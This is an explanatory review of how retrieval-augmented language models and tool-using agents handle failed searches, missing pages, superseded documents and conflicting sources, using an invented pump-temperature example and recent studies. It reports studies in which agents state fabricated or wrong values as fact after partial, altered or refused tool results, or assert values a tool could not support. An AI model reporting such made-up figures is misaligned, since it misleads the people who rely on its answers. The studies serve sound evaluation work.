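# Robustness of language-model decision support to failed retrieval, incomplete documentation and contradictory sources

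## How does a language model turn documents into advice, and where can this go wrong?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step adds passages from a document collection to a language model's input before the model answers a question. Clinicians use RAG to consult treatment guidelines, lawyers to search case law, and plant operators to find the right page of a manual. The output is usually a recommendation with reasons and references, and a person decides whether to act on it.

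Meta AI introduced retrieval-augmented generation in 2020, according to *A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Brown, Roman and Devereux, 2025). It is meant to make up for the limits of parametric knowledge, which is what a model can answer from its training alone. Training stops at some date, covers specialist subjects thinly and leaves out a company's private files. When a model lacks the knowledge to answer, it often makes up something plausible, which is called a hallucination. In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2024) describe retrieval as a move from "closed-book" to "open-book" answering. They also tested retrieval-based legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each still hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time.

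### From a page to a recommendation

Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues (2026) built a system around a 156-page German guideline on cancer of the oral cavity and published its settings in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models*, which makes the steps easier to follow. Their software first cut the guideline into overlapping passages of about 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). An embedding model then turned each passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. Both steps happen before anyone asks the system a question.

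The retriever is the component that selects passages. When a question arrives, it converts the question into numbers in the same way and looks for the closest passages. In this system, it also ran a keyword search, merged the two rankings, and passed the top 20 candidates to a slower model that compared each one with the question and re-sorted them. The best five, called the retrieved context, went into the language model's input, which included nothing else from the guideline.

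The language model then writes the recommendation piece by piece, and each piece depends on the instructions, the passages and the question. The model's parametric knowledge also still influences what it writes. It usually generates the references in the same way as the rest of the text, so a cited page may not support the sentence beside it.

In the last step, a person decides whether to use the advice. Rossi, Mariani and colleagues (2026), in *Where is My Troubleshooting Procedure?*, studied a system for Fincantieri, a shipbuilder whose operators look up procedures in more than 100 manuals. The researchers expect operators to judge each procedure before using it, so the system shows the source text with the answer.

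Information can disappear at any of these steps. Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues point out in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (2024) that very short passages leave some questions unanswerable, while long ones bring in noise. A rule and its exception may also end up in different passages. In *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026), a test on card agreements, accuracy was slightly lower with eight retrieved passages than with the full agreement, mainly because the passages left out conditions and exceptions.

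Ranking has a blind spot of its own. In the usual formalisation, which Sharma (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, sets out, the probability of an answer y to a question x is approximately a sum over the retrieved passages d₁ to dₖ:

P(y | x) ≈ Σ P(y | x, dᵢ) · P(dᵢ | x)

Here P(dᵢ | x) is the relevance of passage dᵢ to question x, and P(y | x, dᵢ) is the chance that the model writes y when given both. No term represents whether the passage is true or still in force, so a withdrawn guideline on exactly the right disease scores very well.

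### What retrieval buys

Vollmer and colleagues tested their system by having five models (DeepSeek-V3.2, Mistral Small 3.2, Qwen3-Next-80B, GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-5-chat) answer 50 clinical questions with and without the retrieved passages. Another language model compared each answer with the guideline and flagged content-level hallucinations, meaning claims that contradicted the guideline or established knowledge, or that included invented specifics. With retrieval, the share of answers containing these errors fell from 42% to 4% across the five models, from 64% to 4% for Qwen3 and from 28% to 4% for GPT-5. Accuracy on a five-point scale rose by 0.64 points overall but by only 0.30 for GPT-5, too little to distinguish from chance with 50 questions. For the stronger models, then, retrieval mostly removed false details from answers that were already fairly good.

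Vollmer and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The experts who rated the answers were not supposed to know which ones had used the guideline, but they guessed correctly 98.5% of the time. Hallucinations are also harder to count than the headline result suggests. In an earlier round, human reviewers flagged 1.3% of the answers that Mistral Small gave without the guideline, while the judge later flagged 36% for the same model. Vollmer and colleagues consider the two rounds not comparable. The study's firmest figure is the 92% recall in the top five passages, which comes directly from the search logs.

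The collection held a single document, which contained the answer to every question and also served as the answer key. By the test's own standard, the document could not be incomplete or out of date, and no other source could contradict it. The drop from 42% to 4% therefore shows what retrieval can do when the documents are complete, up to date and consistent.

### One search or many

The German system searches once per question. Mishra, Niroula and colleagues (2026) explain in *SoK*, a survey of the alternatives, that this design is weak because the search depends entirely on the user's first wording and the model cannot pause to request missing information. In agentic retrieval, the model runs the search itself. It chooses a query, reads the results, rewords the query if the results look poor, and decides when to stop.

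On hard collections, an agent retrieves relevant documents much better than a single search does. *AgenticRAG* (2026) reports recall at rank one, the share of relevant documents that land in first place, on a benchmark of difficult searches. It was 49.59% for an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 8.41% for a single search. *Beyond Semantic Similarity* (Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller gain of 8.7 points on a 100-point measure of ranking quality. Its agent took 107 seconds per query, compared with 0.67 seconds for a single search. That delay is long for an operator responding to an alarm, though not for a lawyer.

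Models also differ in how much they search. On one of the two benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 9.2 searches per question, while the open model gpt-oss-120b averaged 2.4. More searching helps when the right passage exists and the first query missed it. It cannot find a page that nobody scanned, and it may well turn up more documents that contradict each other.

### A pump and four documents

An invented example keeps the different failures apart. An operator asks at what bearing temperature to shut down a cooling pump. The collection contains:

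- the current manual, revision C, with a limit of 85 °C;
- revision B, which revision C replaced, with a limit of 95 °C;
- a bulletin from the pump's vendor, still in force, with a limit of 80 °C;
- a gap where page 41 of revision C should be. That page has the limits for pumping hot liquid, and whoever scanned the manual skipped it.

In a failed retrieval, the answer is in the collection but does not reach the model. The failure is explicit if the search server is down and returns an error message or an empty list. If the search instead returns passages about the wrong pump, or the installation chapter of the right manual, the failure is silent, because the content looks normal but is wrong or incomplete. Silent failures are common with technical manuals. At Fincantieri, many procedures share the same symptoms, and Rossi and colleagues found that the search often ranked the correct text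 below first place or missed it.

*RARE* (Cho and Lee, 2026) measured how much harder search becomes when documents resemble one another. For questions that need four separate facts, a strong retriever found all the evidence in its top ten results 66.4% of the time on Wikipedia, 27.9% on patents, 8.5% on company filings and 5.0% on the US legal code. Two revisions of one manual are probably more alike than most passages in these collections.

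Information can be missing even when the search works perfectly. Suppose the operator asks for the limit with hot liquid, and the search returns results without page 41. The model then lacks sufficient context, meaning enough information to answer. It should abstain, that is, state that the available information does not support an answer. However, the 85 °C limit for normal operation is close by and could be mistaken for the limit with hot liquid.

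If a document is outdated, the advice can be wrong even when every step works as designed. The retriever delivers revision B, and the model reports 95 °C and cites a real page of the manual. But revision B, though once valid, has since been replaced, and the advice is ten degrees too high. Magesh and colleagues describe a similar error in law. LexisNexis's tool gave the "undue burden" standard from the abortion case *Casey* as current law, although the US Supreme Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022.

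A source conflict arises when the model receives both revision C and the vendor bulletin, which are both in force but give limits five degrees apart. The bulletin may apply only to one type of bearing, but the two passages may not contain enough information to settle that. A context-memory conflict arises when a passage disagrees with the model's parametric knowledge, for example when training on other manuals has left the model with 90 °C as the usual limit.

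The classes overlap. If revisions B and C arrive together, the system has both an outdated document and a source conflict. The classes are still worth separating because each needs a different repair: a better search, a scan of page 41, a label on revision B, or an engineer's ruling on which limit applies. The operator may see no difference between them, since each can produce advice with a number, a reason and a reference.

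Barnett and colleagues compiled an earlier list of seven failure points after building three systems, one of which answered 1,000 biomedical questions. Only some of these points apply to the pump example.

| Failure point (2024) | What goes wrong | Class in the pump example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | The collection does not contain the answer | Missing information |
| Missed the top-ranked documents | The answer ranks too low to reach the model | Failed retrieval, silent |
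| Not in context | The search finds the answer, but a later trimming step drops it | Failed retrieval, silent |
| Not extracted | The model has the answer in its context and misses it, often amid noise or contradictions | Sometimes source conflict, otherwise a reading error |
| Wrong format | The model ignores a request for a table or list | None |
| Incorrect specificity | The answer is too general or too detailed for the user | None |
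| Incomplete | The answer omits facts that the context contained | None |

The list has no entry for superseded documents, and contradiction appears only as one reason why a model might miss an answer. The list is also dated. One of its lessons was that a context of 8,000 tokens works better than one of 4,000, whereas the agent that Esfandiarpoor and colleagues tested in 2026 used about 764,000 input tokens per query.

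### Correct, grounded and well cited

An answer is correct if it matches the facts. It is grounded if the retrieved context supports its claims, whether or not that context is true; many papers use the word faithfulness for this. It is well cited if its references lead the reader to the passage that settles the question. Each of these can hold without the other two. Suppose an engineer has confirmed that 85 °C is right for this pump:

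- Correct only: the retriever returns the installation chapter, and the model answers 85 °C from parametric knowledge and cites that chapter.
- Grounded only: the retriever returns revision B, and the model answers 95 °C without a reference.
- Well cited only: the model receives the right page of revision C, garbles 85 into 58, and cites the page. An operator who opens it will find the true value.

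*Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), a study of retrieval in Greek, treats correct but ungrounded answers as the failure that a retrieval system exists to prevent, and one that a correctness score cannot detect. *Orbit AI* (2026) adds an easily overlooked mixed case, in which an answer contains the expected value along with unsupported claims.

*Legal RAG Bench* (Butler and Butler, 2026), a test with 100 questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria, shows how widely groundedness and correctness can differ. When Gemini 3.1 Pro used an embedding model from OpenAI, 96% of its answers were grounded and 77% were correct. At least 19 of the 23 wrong answers must have been grounded, so a groundedness check would have let them through. With an embedding model from Isaacus, the company behind the benchmark, both figures were 95%. Isaacus has an interest in how the products rank, but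 the gap between groundedness and correctness with the OpenAI model does not depend on that ranking.

### How retrieval and reading combine

A simple formula shows how much of the error comes from the search and how much from the model:

P(correct) = r·a + (1 − r)·b

If the retriever finds the right passage with probability r, and the model's accuracy is a with that passage and b without it, overall accuracy is ra + (1 − r)b. With r = 0.9, a = 0.95 and b = 0.3, this is 0.855 + 0.03 = 0.885. The model therefore fails to give the right answer more than one time in ten, even though it is 95% accurate when it has the right passage. Perfect reading (a = 1) would raise overall accuracy to 0.93, and perfect retrieval (r = 1) would raise it to 0.95.

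von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues (2026), in *The RAT*, measured the ingredients for three small open models. One of their tests used questions that need two Wikipedia passages, and a combined search by keyword and meaning found both passages for only 20.7% of them. For Qwen3.5 9B their figures give a of about 0.65, b of about 0.24 and a total of 0.33. For Apertus 8B they give 0.52, 0.25 and 0.30. On this measure the two systems look much the same.

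The two models behave very differently, though. When retrieval failed, Qwen3.5 abstained on 46% of the questions and Apertus on 4%. Over the whole test, Apertus answered about 66% of the questions wrongly and Qwen3.5 about 30%. Some of these answers were probably right but worded differently, since the scoring required an exact match with a reference answer. The formula counts both abstentions and wrong answers as "not correct", but the difference matters to someone standing next to a hot pump.

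The formula also shows when retrieval does harm. *Decide Then Retrieve* (2026) notes that imperfect retrieval can lower accuracy on questions that a model already answers well. In the worked example, a model that scores above 0.885 without any documents would do better without the search. This closed-book score is not the same as b, the accuracy with the wrong passages in the input, because those passages can lead a model away from an answer it would otherwise have got right.

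### What a robust system would do

Zeng, Cao and colleagues (2025) define robustness in two parts in their *RARE* framework, which is unrelated to Cho and Lee's framework of the same name. If a model can answer a question correctly without documents, it should still do so whether the search returns right, wrong or irrelevant ones. If it cannot, it should answer correctly when given the right passage and otherwise decline to answer.

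They tested nine models from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1 families on financial, economic and policy documents. They distorted the questions, reworded the passages, or deleted the answer from the passages. Qwen3-14B had the best overall score, 0.566 out of 1. GPT-4.1 scored 0.645 when only the question changed and 0.438 when only the documents did. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about the systems of late 2026, but the definition does not depend on the scores.

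Von Däniken and colleagues apply a stricter rule than Zeng and colleagues, counting a model as well behaved only if it abstains whenever retrieval fails, even when it could have answered correctly from parametric knowledge. If the context contains only the installation chapter and the model answers 85 °C, the answer is robust under Zeng and colleagues' rule but violates the stricter one. The looser rule suits an examiner, who can use an answer key to see which remembered answers are right, but the operator has no key. For a shutdown temperature, the stricter rule seems better because nobody can check a figure that has no source page.

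## Does the system notice when retrieval fails?

A model can abstain after a failed search only if its input shows that the search failed. An explicit failure returns an error message or an empty result, so the model can detect that it has no answer without any knowledge of pumps.

A silent failure produces no error message. Suppose the operator's search returns ten of the twelve rows in a table of temperature limits. The reply is well-formed, often has a status of "ok", and looks complete to anyone who does not know there should be twelve rows. To notice the fault, the model would have to compare the reply with something else, such as the question, an earlier result or its parametric knowledge. An empty result is a borderline case because it usually shows that something is missing, but can also mean that the search worked and nothing matched.

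### Planting faults in working tools

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often agents notice each kind of failure. The agents carried out 24 multi-step tasks in simulated environments, including a file system, a trading account and a travel-booking service. They did so by calling tools, which are functions that software runs at the model's request. The agents did not search documents, but a search engine is also such a tool, so the results bear indirectly on retrieval.

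Kraishan put a layer of software between the agent and its tools and used it to plant one fault per trial. Three of the faults were explicit:

- a timeout error;
- a tool that disappeared, with a message that it was unavailable;
- a rejected call, as if someone had renamed one of the tool's parameters.

The silent fault let the call succeed and then altered the result, leaving the underlying data intact. It changed a number by 20 to 60 percent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field.

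The study tested six models in three pairs. Each pair had a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before it acts, and a standard model from the same family. The pairs were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without thinking, DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, and two versions of Qwen3. There were 1,920 trials, some without a fault. The analysis excluded 226 trials in which the agent never made the call that would have triggered the fault, leaving 1,694.

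An agent counted as noticing if its next message treated the tool's result as a problem. An LLM judge decided this from the call, the result and that message, without knowing whether the trial contained a fault. Kraishan also labelled 100 trials by hand, and agreed with the judge on 85.9% of the 92 trials that both had coded.

| Planted fault | Agent treated the result as a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
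|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed parameter | 91.2% | 59.2% |
| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents noticed 91.3% of the explicit faults overall. The rates for the three types of fault are almost identical even though each type needs a different repair, which suggests that the agents were reacting to the error message itself.

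The 26.8% is a false-alarm rate, because it comes from trials with no fault. It makes the 58.8% for silent faults less impressive. If agents raise false alarms equally often on altered results, they really detected about 44% of silent faults ((0.588 − 0.268) / (1 − 0.268)). The same correction gives 88% for explicit faults.

The last column records only the final state of the environment, such as which files exist, so its results on silent faults are less reassuring than they seem. A wrong value that an agent reads and passes on leaves that state unchanged but still ends up in the report to the user, which is what matters in decision support.

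Two runs of the same task by the same model often ended differently even without a fault. They matched 84.4% of the time for the standard Claude model and 41.7% for three of the others. Given this variation, only a missing tool clearly lowered recovery. A tester who expected each faulty run to match a single clean run would have blamed the other faults for differences that occur anyway.

Reasoning models detected faults 9.3 percentage points less often than their non-reasoning counterparts but changed their next step 10.4 points more often. The two groups recovered about equally often. Only the Qwen pair shows a solid gap in detection (16.6 points). DeepSeek-R1 sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, so those calls never ran.

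Kraishan also tried instructing the two Claude models to check briefly after every call whether the result was as expected. The rate for silent faults barely changed, from 60.6% to 59.6%.

All six models date from 2025 or earlier, and one person did the human coding. The measure depends on what agents write, so an agent that noticed a bad value and worked around it without saying so would count as having missed it.

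### It depends on what comes back

*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) graded agents' final answers rather than their remarks along the way. The study planned faults in 2,100 runs by four agents working with real files and databases. The agents used Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. When the system refused permission, 15.3% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact, and in most of the rest the agent admitted it had failed. When a tool returned only part of the data, 38.3% ended with a wrong answer. One agent received half the rows of a sales table, added them up and reported total revenue of $32,000, when the true figure was $48,750.

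To confirm that the reply's content made the difference, Kaynar and colleagues kept the tool and timing fixed and varied only the reply. Agents stated a wrong answer in 35.2% of runs after a misleading partial result, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a refusal. An empty result therefore works much more like an explicit failure than a silent one.

Their finding on reasoning seems to contradict Kraishan's. When they stopped the agents from writing out their reasoning, wrong answers stated as fact rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But they compared the same models with and without written reasoning, whereas Kraishan compared models with different training, and Kraishan's measure misses anything a model detects but doesn't mention. It is still unclear whether reasoning models are safer. DeepSeek-V4, a reasoning model, had the lowest overall rate of such answers (5.5%), but it still gave them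 in 27.2% of runs with partial data.

An instruction can help if the fault is visible. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values it could get only from a tool that always returned something unusable. They counted an answer as dishonest if it asserted a value that the tool's reply could not support, or gave a false reason for withholding one. When the tool's reply carried an error status, no answers were dishonest. When the status was "ok", the rate reached 45.3% for values that the tool had replaced with a "redacted" marker. Requiring the model to declare before each answer whether the retrieval was OK or had FAILED reduced the rate of dishonest answers from 14.10% to 0.87%.

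This line worked where Kraishan's did not. Sethi and colleagues credit the wording, which gives the model an approved alternative to answering. The faults also differed, which may matter more, because a redaction marker or a string of garbled symbols is much easier to recognize as an error than a bank balance that is 30% too high.

Truncated results show the same contrast. In the tests by Sethi and colleagues, the reply visibly broke off before the requested value, and only 3.5% of answers were dishonest even without the status line. In the study by Kaynar and colleagues, the partial results contained believable rows, and the rate of wrong answers stayed at about 40% even with an instruction never to invent values.

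Newer models are also vulnerable to believable errors. In *When Tools Silently Lie*, Tao and Yin (2026) altered the results of data-analysis tools, for example by attaching the highest revenue to the wrong store. On 34 numerical tasks, using the same agent software, success fell from 100% to 32% for GPT-5.4-mini, 38% for Qwen3.6-35B and 68% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of these fault studies tested the strongest models of late 2026.

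Repeating the task helped when the fault occurred only once, but not when it recurred. In a larger set of 118 tasks, a second attempt raised Claude Haiku 4.5's success rate from 89% to 100%. In a separate experiment, Tao and Yin corrupted the data on the second attempt as well, as a fault built into the tool would, and none of the 48 retries succeeded.

### Silent failures that nobody planted

Built-in faults are common in at least one collection of working tools. In *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction*, Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan (2026) audited ToolUniverse, which lets AI agents query biological and medical databases. They sampled 63 of its main tools and had an AI system check each tool's documentation, website and programming interface for mismatches that might hide information. The system turned each suspected failure into test questions, which an agent running on Gemini 3.5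 Flash Lite tried to answer.

Two of the researchers manually checked 198 test cases across 15 tools and confirmed 91 failures. Of these, 52 arose in a database's programming interface and 25 in the wrapper, the code that connects this interface to the agent. The most common problem was missing data or fields, with 38 cases. The tests targeted places where the researchers already suspected a fault, so 91 out of 198 is not a general failure rate.

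The Electron Microscopy Data Bank has more than 61,000 entries on the structures of biological molecules, but a search returns at most 1,000. In one case, the agent treated a capped list as complete, and another search would have hit the same cap. According to Singh and colleagues, the agent generally told the user about explicit failures, such as a refused login, but often did not mention that results might be truncated.

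The agent can also cause the failure itself. When asked for clinical trials with violations of FDAAA 801, a US law on reporting trial results, it searched ClinicalTrials.gov for "FDAAA 801 violations". The search returned nothing because the right term was "FDAAA 801" alone. A user could easily take the empty result to mean that no trials had violated the law.

Information can also be lost before the search begins. Muthyam (2026), in *A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, split paragraphs into passages and, as some systems do, discarded very short leftover pieces. This process removed the answers to 23 of 500 questions when passages were 80 tokens long, but only three when they were 140 tokens long.

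### Irrelevant passages

A common silent failure in document search is returning a passage that is true and on topic but does not contain the answer. The harm depends partly on how closely this passage resembles the one that contains the answer.

In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) tested whether passages that closely match the question reduce accuracy more than a similar amount of less related text. They gave two small models one passage containing the answer and 19 without it. In one condition, all 19 were close matches for the question. In the other, 15 of the 19 were replaced with passages from far down the search ranking, and the total length was nearly the same. Phi-2 gave the exact answer to 52.5% of questions when it saw only the right passage, 24.5% with 19 close matches and 30.5% with mostly unrelated passages.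 Close matches therefore reduced accuracy more, but most of the drop remained when 15 of them were replaced. The result also depends on the set-up, since the difference in exact answers disappeared for the other model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, when the passages were longer.

When the input is long, a few misleading passages can cause much of the loss in accuracy. In *The First Drop of Ink* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered 87.0% of questions correctly when all the distracting passages in its 128,000-token input were easy to dismiss. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when a tenth of the distracting passages were hard to tell from relevant ones, and to 62.5% when 80% were. With an input of only 4,000 tokens, raising the share of these harder passages from zero to 80% lowered accuracy by just five percentage points.

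Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, found large effects in stronger models as well. They added distracting text to 11 benchmarks, not all of them about retrieval. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score fell by 9.0% with a random document and by 38.3% with a distractor that a language model wrote for the specific question. Models differed widely. On one test that requires several documents, these question-specific distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 84% to 33% but gpt-oss-120b's only from 77% to 72%. Letting a model work as an agent with tools improved its results on clean input but worsened them on input with distractors.

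### Milder results from ordinary searches

Invented distractors are not what a search engine normally returns. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, therefore used real search results from Wikipedia. They gave 11 models, including GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 1,500 questions with between 5 and 100 passages each. They put the passages in three orders: best first, best last and shuffled. Their three measures were:

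- how often the answer with passages was at least as good as the answer without them;
- how often adding passages left the answer at least as good as with any smaller number;
- how little the score changed with the order.

Every model scored above 80% on all three, and GPT-4o and o3-mini scored above 90%.

The first measure is easier to satisfy than it sounds. It is the share of cases in which f(q, k, o) ≥ f(q, 0), where f is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, q is the question, k is the number of passages and o is their order. If a model gets a question wrong without documents, f(q, 0) is 0 and the condition always holds. Mistral Large failed the condition on about 14% of the questions. If it answered, say, 60% of the questions correctly without documents, it got nearly a quarter of those wrong when given documents.

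Averages also hide losses on single questions, which matter to an operator who has only one question. For most models, more passages generally meant higher average accuracy, but Cao and colleagues found that as passages were added, the models kept getting some new questions right and others wrong that they had previously answered correctly.

In Muthyam's tests, retrieving five passages instead of two raised the share of searches that found the right source from 72.6% to 83.4%. But average answer quality, measured by word overlap with the correct answer, peaked at 0.540 with three passages and fell to 0.426 with five. The model, FLAN-T5-base, is small and old and accepted only 512 tokens of input, so part of the drop may come from text that the system cut off.

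Cao and colleagues found that passage order made little difference on average, although most models did slightly better with the best passage last, next to the question. *BERAG* (2026), which uses questions about images, reports a stronger effect. Qwen2-VL did poorly when the right document was between fifth and twelfth in a list of 20. The newer Qwen3-VL did better overall but still strongly favoured documents in the first four places.

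Muthyam also replaced retrieved passages at random with others from the collection. As the chance of replacement rose from 10% to 30%, answer quality fell steadily from 0.548 to 0.442. Scores varied little across three runs of each set-up, with a standard deviation of about 0.01.

This stability is consistent with the 63.3% agreement between Kraishan's fault-free runs. Muthyam's model always produces the same output from the same input, so only the random replacements varied. The score also averages over 500 questions, so many individual answers could change without affecting it. Kraishan's agents generated text partly at random and took many steps, and two runs matched only if they ended in exactly the same state.

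The good results on Wikipedia are also consistent with the poor ones in the fault studies. Cao and colleagues did not alter any passages, and their models could often answer from their training alone. A useless passage often contains no competing answer, so a model can get the question right without detecting that the search failed. In the fault studies, the agent depended on its tools for the facts, and a wrong value often appeared in place of the right one.

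The pump manual case is more like the fault studies. A model is unlikely to have learned the shutdown temperature of one plant's pump in training, and a page about a similar pump gives a number in the same format and units. For collections like that, a high robustness score on Wikipedia is weak evidence of safety, and Kraishan's 58.8% is probably the more relevant warning.

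## Which does a model follow when a document contradicts what it already knows?

In a context-memory conflict, a retrieved document contradicts what the model learned in training. For example, the model may have learned a limit of 90 °C from other pump manuals, while revision C of this pump's manual gives 85 °C. The model should follow the manual here, because it is better evidence about this pump than a general impression of pumps. But a model that always followed the document would also repeat every misprint and every limit for the wrong pump. Ignoring documents whenever they contradict its training would prevent those errors, but it would also make retrieval pointless.

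### How reliable does the document have to be?

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows what a better policy depends on. Suppose the answer is either A or B, the model is 90% sure of A, and a document says B. Suppose also that documents of this kind are right 80% of the time. If A is true, the document had a 20% chance of saying B. If B is true, it had an 80% chance. Multiplying these by the model's starting confidence gives the new odds:

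A : B = 0.9 × 0.2 : 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.18 : 0.08 = 9 : 4

The model should stay with A, which now has a probability of about 69%. If documents of this kind are right 95% of the time, the result flips:

A : B = 0.9 × 0.05 : 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.045 : 0.095 = 9 : 19

The odds are now 19 to 9 for B. In general, if the model's confidence is p and the document's reliability is r, the odds for A are p(1 − r) to (1 − p)r, so the model should follow the document exactly when r is greater than p. This assumes that a model that is 90% sure is right nine times in ten, and that the document's errors are unrelated to the model's. Agreement between documents also matters. If two independent documents are each right 80% of the time and both say B, the odds are 16 to 9 for B.

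The right policy therefore depends on how reliable the source is, which the model is seldom told. The similarity score used to select the passage measures only relevance. In both examples, the less likely answer also has a probability of more than 30%, high enough that a good adviser would mention it.

### From ignoring documents to following them

Researchers first worried that models relied too little on documents. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) tested T5, an early language model that they had trained further on question answering. They took questions that the model could answer from a passage and replaced the answer in the passage with another name. When they changed one passage to state that the United States had declared war on Taiwan in 1917, the model still answered "Germany". After such swaps, a version trained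 on news questions gave its old answer up to 75% of the time, and a version trained on general questions up to 20%. Larger versions did this more often. Longpre and colleagues treated this as an error and reduced it by training the model on altered passages to follow the text.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that such swaps were too crude, because a passage that calls London the capital of the USA and then mentions the Washington Monument is easy to distrust. They instead had ChatGPT write whole passages that argued coherently for the contrary answer. When GPT-4 was given only two of these passages, it kept its own answer just 8.9% of the time. When it was given one of them and one passage supporting its own answer, it kept that answer more than 60% of the time, which Xie and colleagues call confirmation bias. The test included questions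 that the models had got wrong from memory, so these rates don't measure how often the models chose the correct answer.

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested whether models follow a document that contradicts what they already know. It used 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, Olympic records and recent news, and altered the answer in the accompanying document by small or large amounts. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. The paper's headline figure of "over 60%" applies to only two of the six models, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. When the document was right and the model was wrong, GPT-4o and Claude Opus both followed the document about 90% of the time, so Claude Opus resisted wrong documents more often while accepting correct ones almost as often.

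Models repeated large errors less often than small ones. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 30 mg. GPT-4o repeated the document's figure when it was altered to 45 mg, but when it was altered to 300 mg, GPT-4o gave its own answer of 20 mg, which was also wrong. Rejecting implausible figures is sensible, but it also means that the errors a model is most likely to repeat are the ones a clinician is least likely to notice.

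The model was also less likely to follow the document when it was more confident in its own answer. Wu and colleagues estimated this confidence from the probability that the model assigned to the words of its answer when it had no document. For every ten-point rise in that probability, the model's preference for the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject. A model that applied Bayes' rule, comparing its confidence with the document's known reliability, would switch to its own answer much more sharply.

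They then made the comparison outside the model. Their software generated one answer with the document and one without, ranked each one's probability against those of other answers of the same kind, and kept the answer with the higher rank. On questions where the document or the model's own answer was right, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. But when the document was right, GPT-4o kept its own wrong answer more often, in 8.5% of cases instead of 2.1%. Most of the documents in this test were deliberately wrong. In a well-kept collection, the method would have fewer errors to prevent and could cause more than it prevents.

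### What makes a passage persuasive

A model that is not told how reliable a source is might still judge it from the text, as people do. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) tested which features of a text affect a model's answer. They collected web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, gave models including GPT-4, Claude Instant and Llama 2 one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", and recorded which side the answer took. They told the models to use only the text provided, so the experiment was meant to compare the passages with each other, not with the models' own knowledge.

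Relevance to the question had the clearest effect. Models followed a paragraph noticeably more often after the researchers added a line at the top saying that the text was about the question, although the line added no evidence. Adding scientific references or rewriting the paragraph in a more objective tone made little difference or made models follow it less often. Similarity between paragraph and question correlated positively with how often models followed the paragraph, for every model except GPT-4.

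Relevance is a poor substitute for reliability, because the retriever has already selected the passages for relevance. Both the retriever and the model would favor a page about the wrong pump if it repeated the operator's wording. However, Wan and colleagues tested models that are now old and left out web addresses and publication dates, which a newer model might use.

### Fourteen models and three tools

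The models in these studies received passages and could not look any further, whereas an agent can search again or redo a calculation. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested whether that protects it. Their 14 models included Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and several versions of Qwen3. The agents had one of three tools, and the researchers altered what it returned:

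- **Web search**, for 418 factual questions. Another model rewrote the results so that they supported a wrong answer. For the name of the German chancellor, this could be plausible (the former chancellor Olaf Scholz), invented ("Teslan Fengrave") or unrelated ("11").
- **A sub-agent**, which is a second language model that summarises a document for the first. The altered summary either replaced a main claim with a false one or kept the true claims and added a false one.
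- **A code executor**, for 300 arithmetic problems. It ran the agent's code correctly and then multiplied or divided the output, by a factor of up to 2 for small errors and up to 101 for large ones. For half of the problems it also reversed the sign.

The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer used the wrong content. The override rate is the same share, counting only items the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. The override rate better measures context-memory conflict, because an agent that knows nothing about a subject is supposed to rely on its search results.

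| Wrong content | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search: plausible answer | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Search: invented answer | 36.9% | 26.8% |
| Search: unrelated answer | 12.6% | 6.6% |
| Sub-agent: main claim replaced | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Sub-agent: false claim added | 27.3% | 19.9% |
| Code: small error | 35.5% | 33.5% |
| Code: large error | 24.5% | 22.7% |

These are averages over the 14 models, which differed widely. With plausible wrong answers in the search results, the override rate ranged from 21.3% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 76.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. With small calculation errors, it ranged from 4.7% for Muse-Glimmer-30B to 60.2% for GPT-5.4-nano, which solved 93.6% of the same problems without the tool.

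With search, the thinking versions of two Qwen3 models had lower override rates than the standard versions: 44.1% against 66.4% for Qwen3-235B, and 38.5% against 75.2% for Qwen3-30B. This is some evidence in favour of reasoning models, although in Kraishan's experiment they noticed fewer faults than their standard counterparts.

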